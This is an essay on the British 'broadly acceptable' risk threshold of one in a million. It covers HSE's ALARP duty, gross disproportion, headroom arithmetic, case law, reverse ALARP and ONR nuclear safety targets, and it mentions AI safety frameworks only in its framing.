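# The broadly acceptable region: where the duty to reduce risk stops, and whether catastrophic AI risk can have such a point

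## The duty to keep reducing risk, and the headroom it is meant to remove

The broadly acceptable region is the lowest of three bands into which British safety regulators sort risks to life. It covers risks below about one death in a million per person per year, which regulators do not usually press a business to reduce further. The law sets no safe level. It requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it as long as the next reduction passes a cost test weighted towards safety. This duty should stop a business from treating a safety limit as an allowance to use up, but the broadly acceptable region might restore part of that allowance. The same question arises for companies that build advanced AI systems, because their safety frameworks tie specified safeguards to stated levels of model capability.

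### The duty and the test in Edwards

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is the main statute on workplace safety in Great Britain. It requires employers and others in control of work to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, describes it as goal-setting because Parliament set out what businesses must achieve and let them decide how. Engineers more often use the term "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE says the two terms call for the same tests, although prosecutors must use the one in the relevant legislation. Breach of the duty is a crime, punishable by unlimited fines and up to two years in prison.

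The Act does not define "reasonably practicable". HSE takes the term's meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 personal-injury case in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine's owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

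So the starting presumption favours the safety measure. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. No formula covers the cases in between. For most everyday hazards, inspectors compare the firm's precautions with "relevant good practice", meaning standards that HSE has already judged to satisfy the law, instead of weighing cost against risk. HSE ignores the firm's size and finances, so a firm cannot defend itself by saying it couldn't afford a measure. If the costs of several options are not grossly disproportionate, HSE expects the firm to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another would be much cheaper and only somewhat less safe.

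The legal authority for requiring "gross" disproportion is weaker than its frequent use suggests. Elliott, a consultant who trained as a barrister, and Appleby, a solicitor, argue against the requirement in the trade magazine *SHP*. Edwards was a civil claim, decided 25 years before the 1974 Act, under a mining statute that imposed an unconditional duty. The judges read "reasonably practicable" into that statute and set a high bar for the owner because they were reluctant to weaken what Parliament had written. Asquith acknowledged that the court had too little evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice, so the test did not decide the case. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about deafness from factory noise, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", though two dissenting judges referred to the test. Elliott and Appleby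 conclude that the test has no basis in law or logic. HSE continues to apply it, and no appeal court has settled the matter in the cases they review.

### From Sizewell to three regions

The duty tells a business how to weigh one more precaution. It does not tell the public how much risk will remain afterwards, and in the 1980s a planning inquiry into a nuclear power station forced that question into the open. Sir Frank Layfield sat from January 1983 to March 1985 to hear the case for a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Layfield (1986), in *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*, found that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public, and he wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation. (He presented the report in December 1986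 and the government's publisher printed it in 1987, so both dates are in use.)

Ministers told Parliament in December 1987 that HSE would publish a discussion document in the new year (Hansard, 1987). HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) that February. By July, twenty-four organisations and individuals had sent comments (Hansard, 1988). HSE revised the text in 1992, after Michael Barnes held a further inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point.

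The revised document opens by distinguishing between tolerating a risk and accepting it. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. Accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is". HSE then gives three tests. Society must refuse a risk altogether if the risk is too great or its outcome too bad. No further precaution is necessary if the risk is small enough. A risk between these extremes must be reduced to the lowest practicable level, taking into account its benefits and the cost of further reduction.

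HSE drew the numbers from comparison with risks that people already ran. It put the top of the tolerable range for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, because that was roughly the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Coal-face workers, roofers and offshore oil workers came near it, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots went above it. For a member of the public living near a hazardous plant HSE set the limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying on the roads. (For new nuclear stations it adopted a stricter benchmark.)

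HSE used a different sort of comparison for the lower line. It suggested 1 in a million a year, about the chance of being electrocuted at home, and reasoned that a risk of that size does not worry people or change how they behave, provided that it brings some benefit and proper precautions stay in place. The document also likens it to the chance of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar. This argument is about how individuals regard a risk, not how cheaply someone could remove it. A risk can be trivial to the person who bears it and also very cheap to remove, in which case the Edwards test would require removing it but the lower line would not.

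HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to all risks under the 1974 Act. It also gave a second justification for the lower line. The average person's risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra risk of 1 in a million a year increases it by one part in ten thousand.

| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
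|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 1,000 (workers) or 1 in 10,000 (public) | The activity stops or becomes safer, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those figures and 1 in a million | The business assesses the risk, makes it ALARP and reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million, for workers and public alike | Regulators do not usually ask for further action |

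HSE calls these figures guidelines, to be read with common sense, and says the upper ones "rarely bite" because most British industries do far better. The figures describe individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person is killed. Societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people, has its own criterion, which HSE derived from a study of the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Under this criterion, an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE set no matching lower limit for societal risk.

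HSE still relies on the principles of the framework. In June 2025 it was reviewing the guidelines its inspectors use for ALARP decisions, but it did not intend to change the principles.

### Headroom in a small model

Headroom is the amount by which a business may let a risk rise, or leave practicable reductions undone, without breaching its duty. It is easiest to see under a rule that consists of a ceiling and nothing else. Let L be the ceiling and let r be the yearly risk that a firm's plant imposes on each of its neighbours. The firm's headroom is then

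H = L − r.

If L is the public limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, and the plant's risk r is 5 in a million, the firm has headroom of 95 in a million. It may run the plant harder or cut back on maintenance, and it may turn down a safeguard that would cost it nothing. If it makes the plant safer, its headroom grows by as much as the risk falls.

HSE had this behaviour in view in 1992. For hazards such as radiation and asbestos, HSE explained, the regulator fixes a level that nobody may exceed and the law then requires each employer to do better than that, "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable". The continuous duty does the second job. Suppose a measure costs c pounds a year and lowers the yearly risk of death by Δ for each of n people. Let V be the sum that society will pay to prevent one death. The firm owes the measure whenever

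c < k × V × n × Δ.

The multiplier k stands for gross disproportion. HSE calls it a "proportion factor" and has published no formula for it, but believes that it should rise with the level of risk and that the disproportion "must always be gross", so k is always above 1. The current risk r affects the test only through k. A firm with a risk of 5 in a million therefore faces the same kind of test as a firm with a risk of 0.25 in a million.

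Suppose 10,000 people live near the plant, and a new safeguard would cut each person's annual risk of death from 5 to 0.2 in a million. That would prevent an expected 0.048 deaths a year. If V is £1.5 million, the Department for Transport figure that Elliott and Appleby cite, this reduction is worth £72,000 a year. With k set at 3 for illustration, the firm must install the safeguard if it costs less than £216,000 a year. The continuous duty would therefore require a safeguard costing £100,000 a year. A ceiling of 100 in a million would not require it, because the risk is already below that level.

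The firm responds to the safeguard by expanding output fivefold. The risk rises in proportion, so each neighbour's risk returns to 1 in a million. This is behavioural offsetting, in which increased activity uses up part of a safety gain.

The continuous duty allows the expansion but requires the firm to repeat the computation at the new level of risk. HSE lets a business change how it operates so long as the risk remains ALARP, and it counts production lost through a safety measure as part of the sacrifice. Suppose an alarm system costs £15,000 a year and halves whatever risk is left. Before the expansion, when the risk is 0.2 in a million, the alarm would prevent 0.001 deaths a year, and the firm would have to install it only if it cost less than £4,500 a year. After the expansion, the same alarm would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, and the threshold rises to £22,500. The firm must now buy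 the alarm, which lowers the risk to 0.5 in a million and reverses more than half of the increase caused by the expansion.

Add a floor f at 1 in a million, below which the firm owes nothing more, and that recovery disappears. The expanded plant sits exactly on the floor, so the firm can refuse the alarm. From the moment the safeguard brought the risk down to 0.2, the firm had headroom again:

H = f − r = 0.8 in a million.

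The firm could have used this headroom for something other than growth, such as letting the safeguard decay until the risk rose back to 1 in a million. Without a floor, letting it decay would breach the duty for as long as upkeep passed the cost test. The floor would also let a firm starting at 5 in a million look for a cheaper device that reduced the risk to 1 in a million and stop there.

The headroom here is small. Across 10,000 neighbours, an extra 0.8 in a million means 0.008 more deaths a year, or one every 125 years on average. The ceiling alone would have left headroom of 99.8 in a million. A floor restores the same kind of headroom that a ceiling leaves, but never more than f. How much that matters depends on where the line is, how many people are exposed and whether they would die one at a time or together.

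The continuous duty also leaves some headroom when there is no floor. The firm in the example ended up at a risk above 0.2. HSE also rejects as a fallacy the idea that ALARP obliges a business to raise its standards continually. The test applies at every level of risk, but it does not guarantee that risk always falls. A firm that has voluntarily gone beyond good practice may drop back to it. If new evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought, the firm may relax its controls as long as the risk stays ALARP. HSE is stricter about sites that could cause a major accident, where its guidance *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells staff that relaxation of control measures "will be exceptional".

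The legal dispute over "gross" is about the size of k. Elliott and Appleby would impose civil liability when preventing a death costs less than £1.5 million, which makes k equal to 1. For a criminal conviction they suggest about £0.5 million, or a k of one third. The thresholds in our example would then be £72,000 and £24,000, so the firm could lawfully refuse the £100,000 safeguard under either figure. That loses far more protection in this example than the floor does. But it doesn't create a floor, because for any k above zero a cheap enough measure is still required, however low the risk already is. Once the risk is below a floor, the firm can refuse even measures that cost almost nothing.

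### Three places where a floor can sit

In the model, the floor limited the duty itself. Regulators also put floors elsewhere, and the firm's position depends a good deal on where the floor is.

If the legal duty has a floor, the obligation to reduce risk ends there. The firm at 1 in a million can refuse the alarm without breaking the law, and if a neighbour later dies, a prosecutor cannot build a case on the refusal. The firm has a right to the 0.8 in a million. Such a floor is often a safe harbour, a fixed level at which the duty counts as met without further argument.

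If the floor limits only the regulator's attention, the duty remains but nobody comes to enforce it. The lower line of the tolerability framework is at least a floor of this kind. In 1992 HSE wrote that below it the regulator "need not ask employers to seek further improvement", provided that the low risk will be attained in practice. The firm that refuses the alarm is then in breach, but expects no consequences. It could be wrong if there is an accident, because once a prosecutor has shown that people were exposed to a risk, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. But at a risk of 1 in a million a year for each of 10,000 people, a death occurs about once a century, if deaths occur one at a time. For most practical purposes, the firm therefore keeps the headroom even though it is unlawful.

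A floor on analysis reduces the work a firm must do to find out what the duty requires, but does not change the duty or the inspector's powers. Some limit on analysis is unavoidable. HSE demands more rigorous arguments where the initial risk is greater, and it does not expect a firm to consider hazards that are not a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. Where good practice exists, following it spares a firm "the need (but not the legal duty)" to weigh risk against cost explicitly. In the example, the firm still has to buy the £15,000 alarm if it knows about it. But if it is excused from looking, it may never learn that the alarm exists, or that the threshold has risen from £4,500 to £22,500 since the firm expanded.

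This makes a floor on analysis awkward to combine with a numerical line. The firm needs an estimate of its risk to know that it is under 1 in a million, and another after each change to know that it is still under. If the exemption covers those later estimates too, a plant's risk can rise from 0.2 to 3 in a million while everyone concerned still believes the plant is exempt.

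## British workplace law below one in a million

Whether a British employer must still reduce a risk that has fallen below one in a million a year depends largely on how one reads a single paragraph of *Reducing risks, protecting people*. In it, HSE calls risks in the broadly acceptable region generally insignificant and adequately controlled, and says regulators would not usually ask for more "unless reasonably practicable measures are available". That condition removes most of the exemption, because the duty never extends to measures that are not reasonably practicable, whatever the level of risk. If HSE still asks for the reasonably practicable ones below the line, it asks for the same thing as in the tolerable region. The paragraph ends with a reminder that duty holders must reduce risks wherever it is reasonably practicable to do so. Read literally, it sets no level of risk below which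 the duty ends, and it barely limits enforcement.

The rest of the document mostly supports that reading. HSE treats the upper limit as a matter of equity, since nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk. In both lower regions it relies mainly on comparing what a measure costs with the harm it prevents. HSE also expects firms to follow good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates". Where good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, the employer must provide one even if the only person who uses the machine does so for ten minutes a year and may face a risk far below one in a million.

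HSE's explanation of the line is closer to a prediction of how the cost test usually turns out than to a rule. HSE says that as a firm adds controls, the remaining risk may become so low that further measures are "likely to be grossly disproportionate" to what they achieve. That should be true when measures cost a fair amount and protect few people, but not when a measure is nearly free or protects millions.

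HSE applies something more like a floor earlier in its procedure, when it decides which hazards need controls at all. It counts a hazard as significant unless the hazard both poses a risk that is extremely low or negligible compared with the background risk of death and raises no "societal concerns". HSE uses this term for the wider reaction when a hazard kills many people at once, threatens vulnerable groups or inspires dread.

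Between 1994 and 1999 the public's average yearly risk of death from domestic gas was 1 in 1,510,000, which is below the one-in-a-million line. HSE still enforced the law firmly and publicised annual safety checks, because some landlords were skipping cheap checks on heating and putting their tenants at greater risk. In HSE's view such concerns override averaged numbers. The average was also misleading because it covered everyone in Great Britain, including people with no gas supply and people with well-kept boilers. A tenant with a neglected heater could have been well above the line. In a population of roughly 57 million, that average still meant nearly 40 deaths a year.

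### From "not usually" to "not needed"

HSE's guidance to its own inspectors was inconsistent. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) is the most careful version. It allows HSE, when setting priorities for its resources, to decide not to pursue a firm whose risk is broadly acceptable if "only a small reduction in risk would be achieved". The firm's legal duty remains, so the threshold affects only HSE's enforcement priorities. HSE did not define a small reduction. When a person's yearly risk is already below one in a million, no measure can lower it by more than that, so any reduction is small for the individual, though the total across a large population may not be.

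A firm reading HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* would have reached a different conclusion. HSE wrote this guidance, since withdrawn, for inspectors of chemical plants and similar sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). HSE told inspectors to assume that, below the line, additional measures are not reasonably practicable for a firm that follows good practice, "implying a PF of zero". PF is the proportion factor, the multiplier k in the cost test, and when k is zero no measure can pass, however cheap. Since the law requires only what is reasonably practicable, such a firm in effect has no duty to reduce risk further. HSE softened this by adding that firms should "at least" consider obvious and cheap measures, but a firm can consider a measure and still refuse it.

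The zero fits badly with the rest of the guidance. Two paragraphs earlier, HSE assumed a factor of at least 1 throughout the tolerable region because anything lower would imply "a bias against safety". In the companion document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also withdrawn, HSE told inspectors that even when the risk is close to broadly acceptable, a firm must adopt any measure that costs no more than its benefit, and possibly any that costs up to twice its benefit. Under the two documents together, the factor drops abruptly from at least 1 to zero at one in a million.

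An example shows how sharply the duty drops at one in a million. Suppose that preventing a death is worth £2 million (a round number; HSE's guidance gives £1,336,800 for 2003 and about £1.65 million for 2008). A plant has 10,000 neighbours, each with a yearly risk of 1.1 in a million, and a device would halve that risk. It would prevent 0.0055 deaths a year, worth £11,000, so the firm must buy it at any price up to £11,000 a year, and perhaps up to £22,000. If the starting risk is 0.9 in a million, the device is still worth £9,000 a year, but the firm has no duty to buy it, however little it costs.

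Nobody can measure the difference between those two plants. HSE warned that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The firm's obligation would therefore depend on which side of the line its consultant's estimate fell, which would give the firm a reason to prefer a lower estimate.

Writers outside HSE tended to drop the qualifications. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis 2007), a paper on the oil, gas and petrochemical industries by a director of the consultancy Risktec, describes the broadly acceptable region as one where "no further risk reduction measures are needed". Lewis cites HSE's 2001 framework but leaves out the condition about practicable measures and the reminder of the duty. The firm then only has to maintain its assurance that the risk is still that low. He also places the "ALARP region" between the unacceptable and the negligible, as if the duty applied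 only there. The misreading probably does little harm in his own field, because by his account industrial risks are hardly ever below one in a million. It would matter more for a product or network that imposes a tiny risk on a great many people.

### What the courts ask of very small risks

Only a court can decide whether the duty stops below some level of risk, as HSE acknowledges. In the leading cases, the courts have not set a threshold at one in a million or any other number, but they have excluded some risks from the duty.

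The Court of Appeal gave the 1974 Act its broadest reading in *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). It held that "risk", in the section protecting people other than employees, means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger. Taken alone, that definition would cover almost anything, but two decisions in 2008 narrowed it.

In *R v Porter*, a three-year-old boy jumped from some steps in a school playground, injured his head and later died in hospital. A jury convicted the headmaster of exposing pupils to risk, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that the prosecution must prove a real risk, as opposed to a fanciful or hypothetical one. Children used the steps every day without a comparable accident, and small children meet steps everywhere. If there is no real risk, the court does not consider what precautions were reasonably practicable.

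*R v Chargot*, which reached the House of Lords later that year, concerned the death of a driver whose dumper truck tipped over. The Lords upheld the convictions of two companies and a director. Lord Hope explained that the Act was concerned with material risks, which any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against. Parliament had not aimed it at trivial risks or at creating a risk-free environment.

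The duty therefore covers only "real" or "material" risks, and the cost of precautions is irrelevant for any others. But this test can give a different result from one based on the yearly probability of death. Toddlers often fall on steps, and the court in Porter gave weight to how ordinary such falls are. A toxic release with a chance of one in two million a year is much rarer, yet any competent plant operator would recognise and guard against it. On Lord Hope's wording, the risk of a release looks material even though it falls in the broadly acceptable region. Neither court had to decide such a case, but a prosecutor could argue that an operator who has already fitted detectors and shut-off valves against a release can hardly call the risk fanciful.

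The older authority on real but very rare dangers is *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), which Lord Mance reviewed in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in Baker. A roof fall killed a miner because of "slickenside", an unusual condition in the rock that nobody could detect beforehand. The owner could have propped every roof, but the House of Lords held that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Reid started from the position that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable "in the whole circumstances". He considered that the danger was very rare, and that props would have involved considerable though not prohibitive trouble and expense, given nothing like complete protection, and possibly made the miners feel safer than they were. The owner won without any appeal to a level of risk below which the duty stopped, because rarity was only one of the factors. If propping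 had been cheap and effective, the same reasoning could have gone against the owner.

The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011) gives the strongest support to a firm that wants to treat some level of risk as acceptable. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire factory where, until 1989, the noise was between 85 and 90 decibels over a working day, and she lost some of her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice recommended a limit of 90 decibels. The Factories Act 1961 required workplaces to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

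In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had read the 1961 Act as imposing an almost purely continuous duty. She held that once an employer identifies any risk, the only questions are whether the employer can remove it and at what cost. She could not see "how or where the concept of an acceptable risk comes into the equation". The Supreme Court reversed her decision by three to two. The majority held that safety is relative to the knowledge and standards of the time, and that an average employer who followed the code was not in breach before 1990. The dissenting judges, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, thought employers should have known by the late 1970s that noise below 90 decibels could damage hearing. They also thought ear protection would not have been inordinately expensive.

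Lord Mance disagreed with Smith. He reasoned that weighing a risk against the cost of removing it can only mean that "some degree of risk may be acceptable". He objected that her approach would make an employer aware of any risk "greater than de minimis" (de minimis means too slight for the law to notice) deal with it unless the trouble and cost were prohibitive. HSE's test is milder than the one he attacked, because a cost can be grossly disproportionate to a small risk long before it is prohibitive.

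The risk in Baker, however, was nowhere near one in a million. The trial judge found that long exposure in the high 80s would cause significant hearing loss in "at least a substantial minority" of people. Mrs Baker's own exposure was about 86 decibels, near the bottom of the range. An official standard protected the employers, so the case supports a safe harbour more than a floor for negligible risks. The protection was also temporary. For the average employer, it ended two years after news of a proposed European limit spread in 1988. Two companies that understood the danger by 1983 lost it at the start of 1985, five years before everyone else. Unfortunately, this rule means that a firm that studies its own small risks may become liable sooner than one that doesn't.

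A firm with a risk below one in a million could try to use HSE's guideline as Mrs Baker's employer used the code, but it would have a harder time. The 1972 code recommended a limit to employers, whereas HSE presented its 2001 framework as an account of its own decisions, not as guidance on what individual firms need to do. The paragraph of the framework that the firm would rely on also says that the duty continues.

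Lord Mance's much-quoted complaint about "an unjustified gloss" on the statute was aimed directly at Smith's phrase "at least a substantial disproportion". If "substantial" adds too much to the statutory words, "gross" presumably adds more, so the criticism also applies to HSE's test. But he had already decided the case on the meaning of "safe", and he accepted that the question of whether Smith's main passages on reasonable practicability were correct "does not strictly arise". His remark was therefore obiter, meaning that later courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it. The court's official summary does not mention disproportion at all. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) nevertheless attributes the remark to "the Court". Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had lobbied for the statutory change that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended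 that November, so it had an interest in the stronger reading.

### Withdrawing a measure already in place

Headroom matters only if a firm can use it, most obviously by removing a safeguard. Engineers use the term "reverse ALARP" for the argument that a firm may remove a safeguard because keeping it costs far more than the risk reduction is worth. OGUK, the offshore oil and gas trade body, included a section headed "Avoidance of Reverse ALARP" in its 2014 guidance for the industry, *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making*.

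One problem with the argument is that its result depends on whether a firm does the calculation before or after removing a safety measure. Suppose a gas detector lowers the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of 1,000 people. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the detector is worth £2,000 a year. With a proportion factor of 2, the firm must keep it if upkeep costs less than £4,000 a year, and upkeep is £3,000. Now suppose the firm scraps the detector before doing the calculation. Putting one back would cost £5,000 a year in spread-out capital costs plus £3,000 in upkeep. The total of £8,000 is above the threshold, so the firm may refuse to replace a detector that it had been required to keep.

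HSE lets a firm relax its controls only if the altered controls still keep the risk ALARP. Removing a detector that is still in place and costs £3,000 to keep would fail that test, so the firm has to compare costs with risks before it removes the detector. Otherwise, it could remove the detector first and then quote in its own favour HSE's instruction to inspectors to start that comparison from "the present situation".

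If upkeep were £5,000, the arithmetic alone would justify removing the detector, but HSE would want a wider margin. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that some inputs to these calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not compelling evidence that the measure is unreasonable, unless the firm has already used extreme values. By that standard, upkeep would have to reach about £12,000 before the case for removal became convincing.

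Good practice is a bigger obstacle to reverse ALARP. HSE does not allow a firm to use cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing standards and good practice. According to the HSE checklist, a firm may depart from them only if it can show unequivocally that its alternative is at least as effective. So a low risk estimate cannot justify removing a pressure-relief valve that an engineering standard calls for. A firm can use reverse ALARP to justify removing only those measures that go beyond good practice.

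HSE says a major-hazard site may relax its controls in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought, or when the number of people at risk falls significantly. In both cases the danger has shrunk for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. Nothing in these examples suggests that a firm whose risk is 0.2 in a million because its safeguards work well could let the risk rise back to one in a million.

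The rule against relaxation conflicts with the zero proportion factor in the COMAH guidance. An inspector who applied the zero factor would have had no grounds to insist that a firm with a risk below one in a million keep any safeguard beyond good practice, yet under the rule against relaxation, removing a safeguard should be exceptional. Both documents have been withdrawn, so the general principle is the safer guide. It requires the firm to return to the cost test before removing anything, and it has no exception for low risks.

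### Fifty workers and ten million people

HSE's line is the same for everyone, but the value of removing a risk grows with the number of people who bear it. The table shows what it would be worth to remove a risk of exactly one in a million a year, again at £2 million per death. The last column uses a proportion factor of 2, which HSE records as its nuclear inspectors' rule of thumb for low risks to the public. (For workers they went up to 3, and for high public risks to 10.)

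| People who bear the risk | Expected deaths a year | Yearly value of removing the risk | Yearly cost the firm could have to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00005 | £100 | £200 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | £2 million | £4 million |
| 10 million | 10 | £20 million | £40 million |

At a site with 50 workers, the floor makes almost no difference. Hardly any equipment costs less than £200 a year to buy and maintain, so the cost test alone would let the firm refuse nearly everything. HSE's forecast that further measures will be grossly disproportionate is right for a site this size.

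A floor at one in a million a year would save a firm little, even for quite a serious accident at a single site. In the checklist's worked example, HSE imagines an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year at a plant with 25 years to run. Eliminating that risk is worth £9,283 over the 25 years, at 2003 values. With a proportion factor of 10, the firm might have to spend about £93,000. If the explosion were ten times rarer, at one in a million a year, the figures would fall to about £930 and £9,300, so a floor at that frequency would save the firm at most a few hundred pounds a year.

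The forecast fails when ten million people are at risk. A measure that removed the whole risk for £1 million a year would prevent ten deaths a year at £100,000 each, a twentieth of what society is supposedly willing to pay. The continuous duty would require this measure even without the gross disproportion test. If the duty stopped at one in a million, whoever creates the risk could lawfully refuse the measure.

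As written, HSE's framework partly guards against that result, because its vertical scale combines individual risk with societal concern. A low individual risk alone therefore doesn't make a hazard broadly acceptable. HSE notes that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that the public will not accept, citing the reaction to a railway disaster. But the framework sets no level below which that total is broadly acceptable. In the COMAH guidance, HSE improvised one for rough screening by assuming that it lies about two orders of magnitude below the level at which societal risk is intolerable.

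Enforcement was weaker than the text, because HSE's policy at the time of that guidance was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". HSE hoped that operators would adopt low-cost measures voluntarily, and that safer designs would replace old plants at the end of their lives. Yet a risk that is small for each person but large in total is the only case in the table where having a floor means losing a great deal of protection.

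HSE already uses one in a million as a cut-off in its planning advice. When someone wants to build homes near a chemical plant, HSE advises against most significant developments where a resident's yearly risk would exceed 10 in a million. Between 1 and 10 in a million, it considers how many people would live there and how vulnerable they are. Below 1 in a million, it does not object to ordinary housing on safety grounds, though its criteria differ for places such as schools and hospitals. Thousands of people may therefore move into an area where each person's risk is just under the cut-off. Their arrival doesn't change the risk to any individual living there, but it raises the expected number of deaths and therefore the value of making the plant safer. The plant's operator has to count the newcomers under a continuous duty to reduce risk, but if that duty stopped at one in a million, neither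 the operator nor the planners would have to.

### The review of the inspectors' guidelines

In June 2025 HSE was reviewing guidelines that date from 2001 and had received only minor updates, in 2003. It was also converting the tolerability framework into web pages. Its notice of the review contains no revised wording for risks below one in a million. HSE also did not say there whether inspectors should follow the 2003 position, that the duty still applies and only enforcement may stop, or the assumption in the COMAH guidance that nothing more is reasonably practicable.

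Legislation could change the law before the review finishes. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wanted ministers to replace the gross disproportion test through regulations under the 1974 Act, and Nail expects the effects to reach well beyond the nuclear industry.

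## British nuclear regulation: from safety objectives to levels of regulatory attention

In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, written for the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, Fingleton (2025) objected to the gross disproportion test. He also argued that nuclear regulators had drawn the lower line of HSE's framework in the wrong place, and that operators had come to treat it as a goal. On nuclear sites, this line is a set of numbers that inspectors compare with an operator's radiation doses and accident forecasts. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), began as a division of HSE. Its guide for inspectors, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (current edition 2014), contains nine such numerical targets.

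### A dose of 0.02 millisieverts

Most of the targets have an upper figure called a Basic Safety Level (BSL) and a lower one called a Basic Safety Objective (BSO). ONR expects every new plant to meet the BSLs. If an existing plant exceeds a BSL, ONR will consider shutting it down or restricting its work, unless the operator can show that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term. Once a plant reaches the BSO, ONR prefers its inspectors to spend their time on larger risks elsewhere.

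The objective for the public comes straight from HSE's one in a million. Regulators measure radiation dose in sieverts (Sv), or more often in thousandths of a sievert (mSv). They assume that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small the dose is, which specialists call the linear no-threshold model. For the general population the slope is 5% per sievert, so a person who receives D sieverts in a year has an added risk of death of

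risk = 0.05 × D.

Setting the risk at 1 in a million gives D = 0.00002 Sv, or 0.02 mSv, which is the BSO for anyone living outside a nuclear site. By the same calculation, the legal limit for the public, 1 mSv a year, corresponds to a risk of 50 in a million, half the maximum tolerable under HSE's framework.

For workers, the same method would give an objective of 0.025 mSv, the dose that carries a risk of one in a million at the working population's slope of 4% per sievert. ONR accepts that people who routinely work with radiation could not normally keep their doses so low, so it sets their objective at 1 mSv, a risk of 40 in a million. Inspectors therefore stop pressing for improvements at 40 times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. ONR defends the figure as a dose "consistent with the ALARP principle". Unlike the objective for the public, which started as a judgement about which risks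 are negligible, this one reflects what the industry can achieve.

On paper, a safety objective only marks the level of risk below which the regulator can give less attention, and reaching it does not end the operator's duty. Below that level, inspectors "need not seek further improvements" and can confine themselves to checking the operator's arguments. But ONR says the operator "is not given the option of stopping at this level" and must by law provide a higher standard wherever that is reasonably practicable. An operator may also stop before it reaches the objective if the next step would cost too much. ONR adds in an annex that operators should not generally use the objectives as design targets or as proof that their risks are ALARP.

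ONR also recognises that an estimate can fall on either side of a line by accident. It warns inspectors not to get drawn into arguments about refining a calculation to lower an estimate slightly and meet a target, because a slightly lower number doesn't make an unsafe plant safe. If a plant only just meets a target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the estimate. This guards against the abrupt drop in HSE's old chemical-plant guidance.

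### A line for a hundred deaths

Unlike HSE's general framework, ONR's principles include a lower line for societal risk. Target 9 covers the total risk of site accidents that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The BSL is 1 in 100,000 a year and the BSO is 1 in 10 million. The BSL goes back to the Hinkley Point inquiry of 1990. HSE drew on its findings to suggest that an accident causing between one hundred and several hundred deaths should not happen more than once in 100,000 years.

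Most of these deaths would be cancers that appear long after the accident, among very large numbers of people who each received a very low dose. ONR counts them over a hundred years and across the UK population. The total is uncertain because it comes from multiplying tiny individual risks by millions of people. Fingleton notes that the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie radiation law in most countries, cautions against adding up very low doses to predict deaths. ONR treats Target 9 as a stand-in for the wider effects of a disaster, including environmental damage and cleanup costs, which it doesn't count separately.

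This floor makes little difference for an accident that kills exactly 100 people. At a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year, such an accident causes an average of 0.00001 deaths a year. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, removing the risk altogether is worth £20 a year, so the operator could reject almost any measure under the cost test even without the floor.

The category has no upper limit on deaths, however, and ONR's lower line is 1 in 10 million a year for every accident in it. At that frequency, preventing an accident that killed 10,000 people would be worth £2,000 a year, and preventing one that killed a million would be worth £200,000 a year. For doses to one person off the site, ONR uses a sliding scale. The objective for accidents giving 0.1 to 1 mSv is 1 in 100 a year, and it falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in dose, down to 1 in a million for anything above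 1,000 mSv. ONR has no similar scale for the number of deaths. The operator's continuing duty to reduce risk limits the effect of this gap, because ONR requires the ALARP case to include all the societal effects directly attributable to the accident.

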